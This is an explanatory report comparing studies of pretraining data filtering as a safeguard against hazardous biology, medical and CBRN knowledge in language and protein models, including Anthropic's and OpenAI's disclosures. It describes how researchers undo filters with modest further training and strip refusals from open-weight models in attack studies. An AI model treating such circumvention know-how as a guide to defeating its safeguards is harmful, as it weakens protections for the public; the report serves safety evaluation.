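EleutherAI released 18 models, the baseline and 17 variants with different filters and safeguards. For most of them it also released copies saved during training, up to 101 per model, so researchers can see when a model learned something. O'Brien and colleagues published the full pretraining corpus of 410 million documents and the annealing corpus of 89 million, both marked as unfiltered, along with the two corrected versions of the WMDP test and the code for filtering and evaluation.

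The researchers withheld the documents that the filter removed, "in an abundance of caution". They also did not publish the cleaned corpus, which anyone could have compared with the original to recover the removed documents. Those documents are still public as part of the original corpus, but the researchers did not release anything that identifies them. They also blacked out the parts of their printed prompts that define what counts as a biological threat. The public collection contains neither the trained classifier nor the 1,000 questions based on abstracts.

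Outsiders can repeat some parts of the study much more easily than others. Running the tests and the fine-tuning attacks on the released models takes little compute, and researchers who register can get the WMDP papers used in the attacks. Outsiders can also search the original corpus for any topic and count what a filter should have caught. Reproducing the filter exactly is harder, because they may have to rebuild parts of it and cannot check the result against the researchers' own list of removed documents. Retraining the models is expensive, since the contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000 and a single run took about five days on 128 high-end chips.

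Anyone with a few graphics chips can check the most important claim without that expense. They can download the baseline and a filtered model and test whether the filter has as large an effect as the researchers reported. EleutherAI invites people to try, and says it wants to know of situations where filtering holds up less well than its experiments suggest.

### How far the results carry

The models are small and contain little knowledge by commercial standards. The researchers stopped training once the baseline reached about 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, scored 72% on the same test. The researchers think this is probably because it had far more training data and more tuning. A larger model might learn more from the few documents a filter misses, or infer more from related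 material that the filter leaves in. This experiment cannot show whether that happens, because it used only one size of model. Other teams have since run open filtering studies at other scales.

The filter was also well suited to removing what the WMDP test measures, because the researchers built its keyword list and trained its classifier using a collection that includes the papers behind the test's questions. They acknowledge that they assumed access to labelled examples of the knowledge they wanted to remove, and that they used WMDP as their target instead of working out where acceptable biology ends. A developer worried about real weapons would have to draw that line itself and might have far fewer good examples to train a classifier on, so its filter could easily perform worse.

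The tests use multiple-choice questions to measure factual recall in one branch of one subject. They do not measure whether a model can plan an experiment, fix a failed one or read a laboratory photograph. The researchers did not train their models to follow instructions, so nobody could ask them for help as a user would ask a commercial chatbot. They also describe their attack results as a lower bound, since a cleverer attacker might get more out of the same models.

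Their one test of a different kind of harm gave a mixed result. They used two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and measured how readily each complied with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. With no attack, the filtered model scored 0 and the unfiltered one 0.16. When the researchers filled the prompt with examples of compliance, the filtered model did worse, scoring 0.85 against 0.67. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the two scored about the same.

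Meta's claim that pretraining filtering contributed to Muse Spark's strong refusals is plausible for plain requests, since the filtered model in this pair also complied less when nobody was attacking it. But that advantage disappeared under attack, and one small pair of models is weak evidence about a commercial system.

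## Open studies at other scales and in other domains

Deep Ignorance removed one subject from models of one size by deleting whole documents from their training data. Developers of closed models train much larger models, may worry about other subjects, and might use finer filters. Other teams have varied the size, the subject and the filter, mostly with models smaller than those in Deep Ignorance.

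### Filtering tokens instead of documents

In January 2026 Rathi and Radford published a test of a filter that removes individual tokens. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to filter it out while preserving biology, the most closely related field. Their definition of medicine covers diagnosis, treatment, drugs and virology, but not public health or epidemiology.

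They had good reason to look inside documents, because about 77% of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those were medical.

To train a token classifier, Rathi and Radford needed text with each token labelled as medical or not. They labelled it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They used one that other researchers had built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, and had Claude models describe its features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then labelled its neighbours medical if they activated at least one,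 so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Labeling a whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It reads text in both directions, because the words that show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may come later in the sentence. On web pages it had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.894 out of a maximum of 1.

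The researchers used the classifier in two ways. In *masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and removal had the larger effect.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With token-level filtering, they did slightly worse at biology and no worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also turned these models into simple chatbots and asked them common health questions. Asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained on document-filtered data correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong microbes.

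In the same study, leaving the first 40% of training unfiltered made the filter about ten times less effective. A developer that filtered only the later part of its pretraining data could truthfully say that it had filtered pretraining data while gaining little from it.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token removal caused a "7000× compute slowdown" on medicine in their largest model. They measured each filtered model's *loss*, or how badly it predicts text, on medical articles. They then used a series of unfiltered models of different sizes to estimate how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the amount of computing the filtered model used, divided by that estimate.

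The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing.

The 7,000 figure is probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The computing needed to train models this way grows roughly with the square of their size, so the 61-million-parameter model used about 1/900 as much as the largest one. The matching unfiltered model would be even smaller, which suggests that the estimate extends the trend beyond the main series of models.

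More importantly, the figure does not measure how much further training would undo the filter, and that amount is far smaller. Glarou and Jaggi measured it in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, again using medicine. They counted how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering, roughly the length of a novel, and 230,000 after token filtering, compared with about 20 billion tokens for pretraining. Their own method, which adds to filtering by periodically training the model not to predict medical text during pretraining, raised the amount to 2.09 million tokens, still only about 0.01% of pretraining.

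These numbers are small partly because the attacker is only recovering the ability of a small model. An attacker who uses 100,000 tokens recovers the medical ability of a one-billion-parameter model, which is too weak to be worth consulting about medicine.

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method published alongside the WMDP test. In their largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't support claims about filtering whole documents. In Deep Ignorance, document filtering withstood more than ten times as much tampering as circuit breaking. The two studies used different safeguards, tests and model sizes, so either gap may be specific to its setup.

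### When the filter misses documents

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that shows how much a filter's recall matters. They mixed general text and code with material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of the four made up about 0.25% of the total.

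In one version of the experiment, researchers labelled only half of the training data, so the filter left in roughly half of the material on each unwanted subject. Removing the other half had very little effect. The resulting 800-million-parameter models predicted text on those subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training.

Roland and colleagues mainly tested an alternative to filtering that worked better when labels were missing. It steers what a model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, which the developer can switch off for most users and leave on for trusted ones.

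Rathi and Radford similarly found that when they deliberately corrupted some of their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, but this also removed more harmless text.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers also filter data for specialised biology models. A *protein language model* is trained to fill in hidden parts of the amino acid sequences that make up proteins, and biologists use it for tasks such as predicting what a mutation will do. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. The team included researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio.

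Proteins are easier to filter than web text, because public databases record which organism each one comes from. The researchers could mostly look up what to remove, where Deep Ignorance had to rely on a classifier's guess. They defined six exclusion sets, each inside the one before:

- all viral proteins, plus similar proteins from other organisms
- all viral proteins
- proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants
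- proteins from viruses that infect humans
- proteins from viruses on a list of pathogens of concern
- proteins from influenza A

They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data filtered with the four broadest sets, but used only the two broadest sets at 3 billion. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For other proteins it rose by about 0.23 either way.

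As filters became broader, their effect grew less than the amount of data they removed. In the 650-million-parameter models, removing human-infecting viruses, which made up 0.11% of the data, had nearly two-thirds of the effect of the broadest filter, which removed 4.8%. The extra weak filter in Deep Ignorance showed the same pattern.

Averages also obscured large differences between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. The unfiltered model was best at predicting that family, so its performance had the most room to fall there. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference to predictions about mutations.

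Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability. Even the largest model returned to the unfiltered level after at most 24 exaFLOPs of computing (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), which costs less than $80 in rented chip time. This estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Good text on weapons would be harder to collect, so the $80 figure does not carry over to chatbots.

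Maiwald and colleagues withheld the model weights, the filtered data and the code for further training because of the possible hazard. Others can rebuild the experiment from public sequences and the published settings, but they cannot download the models and check them as they can with Deep Ignorance. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance.

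### Evo 2, whose developers named what they left out

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers said they had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, which they made public. This gave outsiders a claim specific enough to test. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) evaluated the 7-billion-parameter version in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, using a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

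Excluding human viruses from Evo 2's training data seemed to work at first. The model's predictions about mutations in those viruses had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory measurements, which made them close to useless. About 29 hours of further training on viral genomes, using one high-end chip, raised the correlation to 0.164. That was close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

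Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on some viruses restored a model's ability to predict others. Training on other species from the same genus restored it for a held-back species in less than an hour of chip time. The model recovered much less when they held back a whole genus. In one virus family it improved by about 20% but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it did not improve significantly. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that removing some virus families mostly did not affect performance on the others. Filtering out one species but keeping its close relatives therefore offers little protection, while filtering out a whole group seems to leave a more lasting gap.

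The more surprising finding came from a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from a network's internal activity. The researchers fitted it to a few thousand laboratory measurements of mutations, without training Evo 2 any further. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as good as the unfiltered protein model. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Evo 2 already contained the knowledge. In a separate test, a probe predicting how lethal influenza strains are to mice reached 0.46, and they conclude that the model had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filter.

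This evidence is weaker than it first appears. With the same method, Llama 3.1 8B, a text model with no training on DNA sequences, did about two-thirds as well on mutations and a little over half as well on influenza, so much of the signal must come from the measurements used to fit the probe. The researchers also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much the exclusion had reduced the signal. The remaining signal may be general knowledge of genomes learned from other organisms. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a blog post about the work, Wei, Siegel and Henderson add that a correlation of around 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse.

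### Why toxic text gives different results

Filtering looks less useful when the target is a general tendency, such as abusive language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but were better at recognising toxicity and easier to correct in post-training. Past a certain amount, more toxic text seemed to make the models harder to correct again. Rathi and Radford cite Maini and colleagues (2025), whose pair of chat models O'Brien and colleagues attacked, as further evidence that reducing toxic text makes a model harder to control when users send toxic requests.

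O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between precise knowledge and diffuse habits offers one explanation. A model needs specific facts to answer a question about virology, and a filter can withhold them. It needs only ordinary words and a sense of tone to write an insult, and it can learn those almost anywhere in its training data. It also has to recognise abuse to avoid it.

Rathi and Radford explain that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting their unfamiliar words. Filtering out toxic text doesn't provide this cue, because the same words appear in other contexts in the training data. In the paper's experiment, after the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions.

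But the filtering method also mattered. The model trained on document-filtered data learned to refuse ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtering targeted precise knowledge in both cases, so the distinction between knowledge and tendencies cannot explain the whole difference. Meta's claim that filtering improved Muse Spark's refusals could be right or wrong depending on the kind of filter, which Meta does not specify.

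Filtering also made the models worse at telling apart medical specialties such as neurology and infectious disease. A developer that removed all virology data might find it hard to teach the model to answer safe virology questions and refuse dangerous ones.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) describes image generators trained only on images that a safety classifier had passed. One of them still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%. The models may have combined harmless elements into unsafe pictures, or the classifier may have missed some unsafe training images.

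Hacking falls somewhere between knowledge and tendency, because it draws on ordinary programming skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity research papers and measured how well the model predicted similar papers, but a model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in software.

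### The studies compared

The table covers the studies that removed knowledge. "Cost to undo" means the further training needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Subject removed | What others can get | Effect of filtering | Cost to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to biological threats | Models, unfiltered data, code | Near chance on one version of the WMDP test | Not fully undone after 305 million tokens |
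| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medicine | Code | Near chance on two medical exams | 1.5 times as much text as unlearning for document filtering, 13 times for token removal |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 113 million to 1.03 billion | Medicine | Code | Worse at medicine and, to a lesser degree, biology | 100,000 tokens for document filtering, 230,000 for token filtering, at the largest size |
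| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp in the test of scale | Description of method and data sources | Worse on removed subjects, little change elsewhere | Not fully undone with about 0.5 million tokens per subject |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Viral proteins | Description of method, public source data | Worse on viral proteins, little change on others | Under $80 of computing |
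| Wei and colleagues, on Evo 2 | 7 billion | DNA of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Model and training data | Very poor predictions about viral mutations | Under 1 chip-hour for close relatives, about 29 for mutation predictions |

The amounts of training needed to relearn filtered material are hard to compare across these studies, because they measure different things. Matching an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles can be much easier than matching its score on exam questions. The Deep Ignorance models also had more to relearn than a one-billion-parameter model does.

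### Scaling up to frontier models

Four of the teams trained models of increasing size, and three found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues up to 3 billion, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can pick up from any text. They suggest that bigger models lose more to filtering because a larger share of what they learn about a subject comes from text on that subject. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and kept virology in the data for this test. Glarou and Jaggi found that the gap on medical benchmark questions widened with token filtering, but with document filtering it was about the same at 1.03 billion parameters as at 113 million.

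The evidence on undoing a filter is less consistent. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took more additional training in larger models, both in total and as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Glarou and Jaggi, who also gave larger models more data, found that undoing document filtering took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens of text at every model size, so the amount fell sharply as a share of pretraining.

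Frontier models are trained at a far larger scale than the models in these experiments. OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on 550 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford's largest model was trained on about 36 billion, assuming the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The difference in training compute is probably much larger, because frontier models also have more parameters, although developers of closed models rarely publish the number.

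If the trend continued, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models would be wider at frontier scale than for any model in the table, but the filtered models also improved as they grew. If document filtering still caused a 30-fold slowdown at frontier scale, the filtered model would perform as well on the removed subject as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, which would still be a very large model. The 7,000-fold slowdown from removing single tokens would be far more reassuring, but no developer has said that it filters this way.

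The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples it finds with a search tool. Their labels also came from models much more capable than the ones they were training, and a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to do the labelling. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also raises the question of whether unsafe abilities could emerge from text that a filter has correctly passed as harmless. This matters more for models that are better at working out what is missing.

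## What developers' own experiments show when the data stay private

The largest models in the open studies have about 7 billion parameters. Companies that build much larger models could run the same comparisons on their own data, and two have published more than a sentence about the results. Anthropic trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, but released neither the models nor the data. OpenAI released the weights of a filtered model, gpt-oss, but not its training data or an unfiltered version.

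### Anthropic's paired experiment

Chen and colleagues published their experiment in August 2025. They wanted to remove information about CBRN weapons without making the model worse at ordinary science, and they tried six ways of finding it:

- A small language model, fine-tuned on examples labelled harmful or harmless, judges each document.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, flags text that breaks a written set of rules about CBRN content.
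- A "canary" model, fine-tuned on harmful CBRN text, tries to predict the document. If it does much better than an ordinary model, the document probably resembles that text.
- A model does the same after reading harmful documents in its prompt, with no fine-tuning.
- FastText, a very cheap classifier, looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- A program counts how densely the names on a CBRN watch list occur in the document.

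They chose the small fine-tuned model, which cost far less to run than Sonnet and was almost as accurate on their synthetic test documents. Its F1 score was 0.94, against 0.96 for Sonnet with written rules. Adding the watch list to the small model did not consistently improve it.

The researchers produced the harmful test documents by asking a version of Claude without refusal training to answer WMDP questions. They later used WMDP questions to measure the filter's effect. The classifier they picked was therefore already known to be good at recognising answers to the questions in the final test, and it might do worse on other weapons-related text.

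They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They built the filtered set from a larger pool to keep the number of examples equal, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had repeated some documents. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, school-type chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy.

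They also read some of the documents the classifier had flagged and agreed that these contained the material they meant to remove. This is some evidence of the filter's precision, but it doesn't show how many harmful documents the filter missed.

### How 2.9 points become 33%

The fall from 33.7% to 30.8% is 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe it as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above guessing, which on four-choice questions is 25%:

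(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's lead over guessing was 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's, and its raw score was less than 9% lower.

Subtracting the guessing rate makes sense, but when scores are this close to it, small errors can change the percentage substantially. Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

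A model without the tested knowledge may also score above 25%, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. Some of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above 25% may therefore come from guessing strategies like this, which filtering would not remove. In that case, the filtered model lost more than a third of the knowledge the test was supposed to measure.

The same formula can be applied to the scores from Deep Ignorance, on the version of the biology test without the shortcut questions.

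| Study and filter | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Fall in points | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7 | 30.8 | 2.9 | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, extra weak filter | 43.0 | 38.0 | 5.0 | 28% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 43.0 | 35.4 | 7.6 | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | 43.0 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but by this measure Anthropic's filter did slightly better than one that removed only about 1% of the documents in the main stage of training.

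Anthropic's unfiltered model also did poorly on WMDP, scoring 33.7%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 72% on the WMDP biology questions. Chen and colleagues describe the size of Anthropic's model only as "medium", but it is probably far weaker than any Claude model that Anthropic sells.

Nobody can tell how the result would carry over to a stronger model. Suppose a commercial model scored 85% without a filter. It would score 65% if filtering removed a third of its lead over guessing, or about 82% if filtering removed 2.9 points. Both results fit what Anthropic published, and in neither case could the company say that the model lacked the knowledge.

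### What readers cannot repeat

Chen and colleagues disclosed much more than a system card contains, including the types of classifier, the design of the comparison and the scores. They did not disclose the models' size, the share of documents they removed or what was in the corpus, and they released neither the classifier nor the models. They give the filtering threshold as 0.939, but that number can't be interpreted without the classifier that produces the scores.

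They also tried several thresholds and don't explain why they highlighted this one. Researchers who pick the best-looking of several noisy results tend to overstate the effect a little. An outsider with access to the models could rerun the test on new questions to see whether the gap remained.

The filter targeted all CBRN material, but WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so the experiment gives no evidence about the filter's effect in those two areas. The researchers also left relearning to future work, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the knowledge the filter removed.

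Still, the experiment is useful evidence. Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues worked at the same time on different data with different filters, and both teams lowered WMDP scores without much damage to general knowledge. That agreement makes Anthropic's result easier to believe. But Chen and colleagues don't say that Anthropic trained any commercial Claude model on filtered data, so the result supports claims only about their experimental models.

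### Whether Anthropic filtered Claude Opus 4

Three months before the post, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. This was a precaution, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was that capable. If the company was going to filter the training data for any commercial model, Opus 4 was an obvious candidate.

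The data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Anthropic used nearly the same words a year later for Claude Fable 5. The 2025 card's section on CBRN risks covers testing in detail but names no data filter.

On the same occasion, Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a separate account of its safeguards. One table lists the measures that protect Opus 4 from misuse, all of which act on the finished model. They include classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and access controls for trusted users.

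Anthropic describes these measures as layers of defence, and an effective filter would have been a natural layer to mention. The omission suggests that Anthropic did not rely on one, but doesn't prove that there was none, because the table covers deployment and Anthropic refers readers to a longer safeguards report for a fuller discussion.

The test results don't settle the matter either. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold for concern, which was 27. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had scored 18. Anthropic described Opus 4's performance on dangerous bioweapons knowledge as "mixed". A filter could produce gaps like these, but so could ordinary weaknesses in the model. Anthropic also considers the human grading on this test unreliable.

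Anthropic also gave Opus 4 search and research tools for its knowledge tests, so the scores reflect what the model could look up as well as what it had learned. This makes them a poor guide to what was in its training data.

In one trial, small groups had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People using an Opus 4 model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet, although every participant made critical errors. If Anthropic did filter Opus 4's training data, the company was still not confident enough to do without the ASL-3 safeguards.

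In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the graders gave Anthropic zero for disclosure of how it processes data, for what purpose and with what techniques. They found "deduplication and classification" too vague a description of its methods, partly because the word "including" allows for others. One of their examples of an acceptable purpose is simply removing toxic data. When invited to say more, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary.

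### Anthropic's later explanation

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering "wasn't the right fit" for preventing chemical and biological misuse. (He is not the Wei whose team tested Evo 2.) He acknowledged that filtering, where it works, would protect against both jailbreaks and stolen weights.

He explained the decision by saying that removing only information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, he said, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried to account for this in its filtering but had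 not gained enough assurance.

Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, the screening programs that guard Opus 4, because it can update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Jerry Wei left open whether filtering might be suitable for subjects with little legitimate use, or for research papers on controlling AI systems.

Kyle O'Brien of the Deep Ignorance team welcomed the disclosure but thought the community needed more evidence before changing its mind about filtering. Speaking for himself, he asked whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple list of banned terms or in several stages. He asked how much related knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had tried to restore that knowledge with safe data. He also asked whether it had tested the models with textbook-style questions or more realistic tests written by experts, and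 whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

Jerry Wei reported that Anthropic had found that narrow filtering had a small effect. But he was making a prediction when he wrote that better results "likely would have required" removing a very broad set of knowledge. The published case against broad filtering therefore rests partly on a prediction that Anthropic may not have tested.

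O'Brien also had a practical reason to doubt the forecast. In his team's work, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. He suggested that a company could pretrain a model on filtered data and give that version to nearly all users. It could then train a second version further on the removed material and offer it only to registered users such as biologists. This would answer much of the objection about scientific usefulness, though the company would have to maintain two models. It would not answer the objection about tools, since the filtered version could still search for what it lacked, and O'Brien and colleagues had found that filtered models could use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

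Jerry Wei's account is compatible with the August 2025 experiment. Filtering removed a third of the model's small lead over guessing, which might well count as a "relatively small" effect. The standards also differed. A filter could easily meet Chen and colleagues' standard, lowering a test score without doing harm elsewhere, and still fail Jerry Wei's, which was making a capable model unhelpful to someone building a weapon.

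Companies gain little by announcing that a safety measure disappointed them, which makes his statement about narrow filtering more credible. His statement about the drawbacks of broad filtering deserves more caution, because Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping biology in its models. Neither statement includes a figure that anyone could check.

His explanation helps in reading Anthropic's later system cards. The "classification" mentioned in the Fable 5 card of June 2026 is probably not a broad biology filter, though the company may still remove a narrow set of weapons documents.

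### What OpenAI did to the data for gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it trained the models on trillions of tokens of text and filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. The model card's paragraph on pretraining data doesn't mention this.

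Halving a dataset is less precise than filtering out the dangerous documents. If OpenAI chose which documents to cut at random, about half of the dangerous ones would remain. In the OLMo models, recall of a fact rose with the logarithm of its frequency, so halving the frequency of a common fact should weaken recall only slightly. The cut would matter more for rare facts, since one that appears in a single document would have an even chance of disappearing.

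OpenAI does not say how much the CBRN filter removed or how accurate it was. Post-training also included a wide range of science problems, which could have restored some biology knowledge.

### The worst-case fine-tuning study

Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so OpenAI tried to find out what a well-funded attacker could get from gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused. Then they trained it further on biology problems, with access to a web browser.

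The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from earlier that year, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It generally did slightly better than the best open-weight models from other developers, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated those models by not fine-tuning them. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk category, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss also stayed below that category.

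This is good evidence about the capability claim, because the researchers tried hard to make the model dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about the filter, because the browser gave the model access to public text of the kind the filter had removed. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the gains in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals.

OpenAI did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed, though it notes that doing so might have produced further gains. This experiment would have been the closest match to the relearning tests in the open studies, and only OpenAI could have run it, because no one else has the documents.

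### Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini

Wallace and colleagues tried once to measure the effect of their data choices, by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology because OpenAI had not halved the biology datasets for that model. To make the comparison fairer, they first trained the refusals out of o4-mini as well.

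The two models did about equally well at biology. The researchers wrote that gpt-oss's biology performance was "actually not off trend". They concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains, but that attackers might not benefit much from training gpt-oss on extra biology data.

They describe the result as a finding about filtering, but the difference they identify between the two models is the halved datasets. They don't say whether o4-mini's data went through the CBRN filter. OpenAI had been using that filter since GPT-4o, so it may well have applied it to both models. If so, the comparison tested the effect of halving the datasets, not the effect of the filter.

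On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the larger gpt-oss model answered 16.8% correctly and o4-mini 23.4%. OpenAI attributes the gap to size, since smaller models know less about the world. If gpt-oss knew fewer facts in general but still matched o4-mini at biology, either it kept most of its biology knowledge despite the data changes or the biology tests mostly reward reasoning. The scores aren't enough to tell which.

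### Tests by outsiders

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested gpt-oss for OpenAI with four sets of questions on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and advanced biology. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In a wider assessment that included experts questioning the models by hand, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

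The human pathogens test is the most relevant of these because it covers essential knowledge for working with a chosen set of pathogens, knowledge that a CBRN filter would presumably target. A large gap on this test would have suggested that the filter worked. But SecureBio's average covers four tests, and the fine-tuned model had learned to look things up, so a gap in its memory might not show.

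OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The recommendations that OpenAI describes cover the attack, the tests and the assumptions about attackers, but not a comparison with an unfiltered model.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw no sign in the published scores that gpt-oss had lost much ability on any biology task. He argued that filtering virology text well should greatly lower scores on VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, and that this did not appear to have happened. In OpenAI's results, every model tested on SecureBio's virology questions, including gpt-oss, scored above the human average of 40%.

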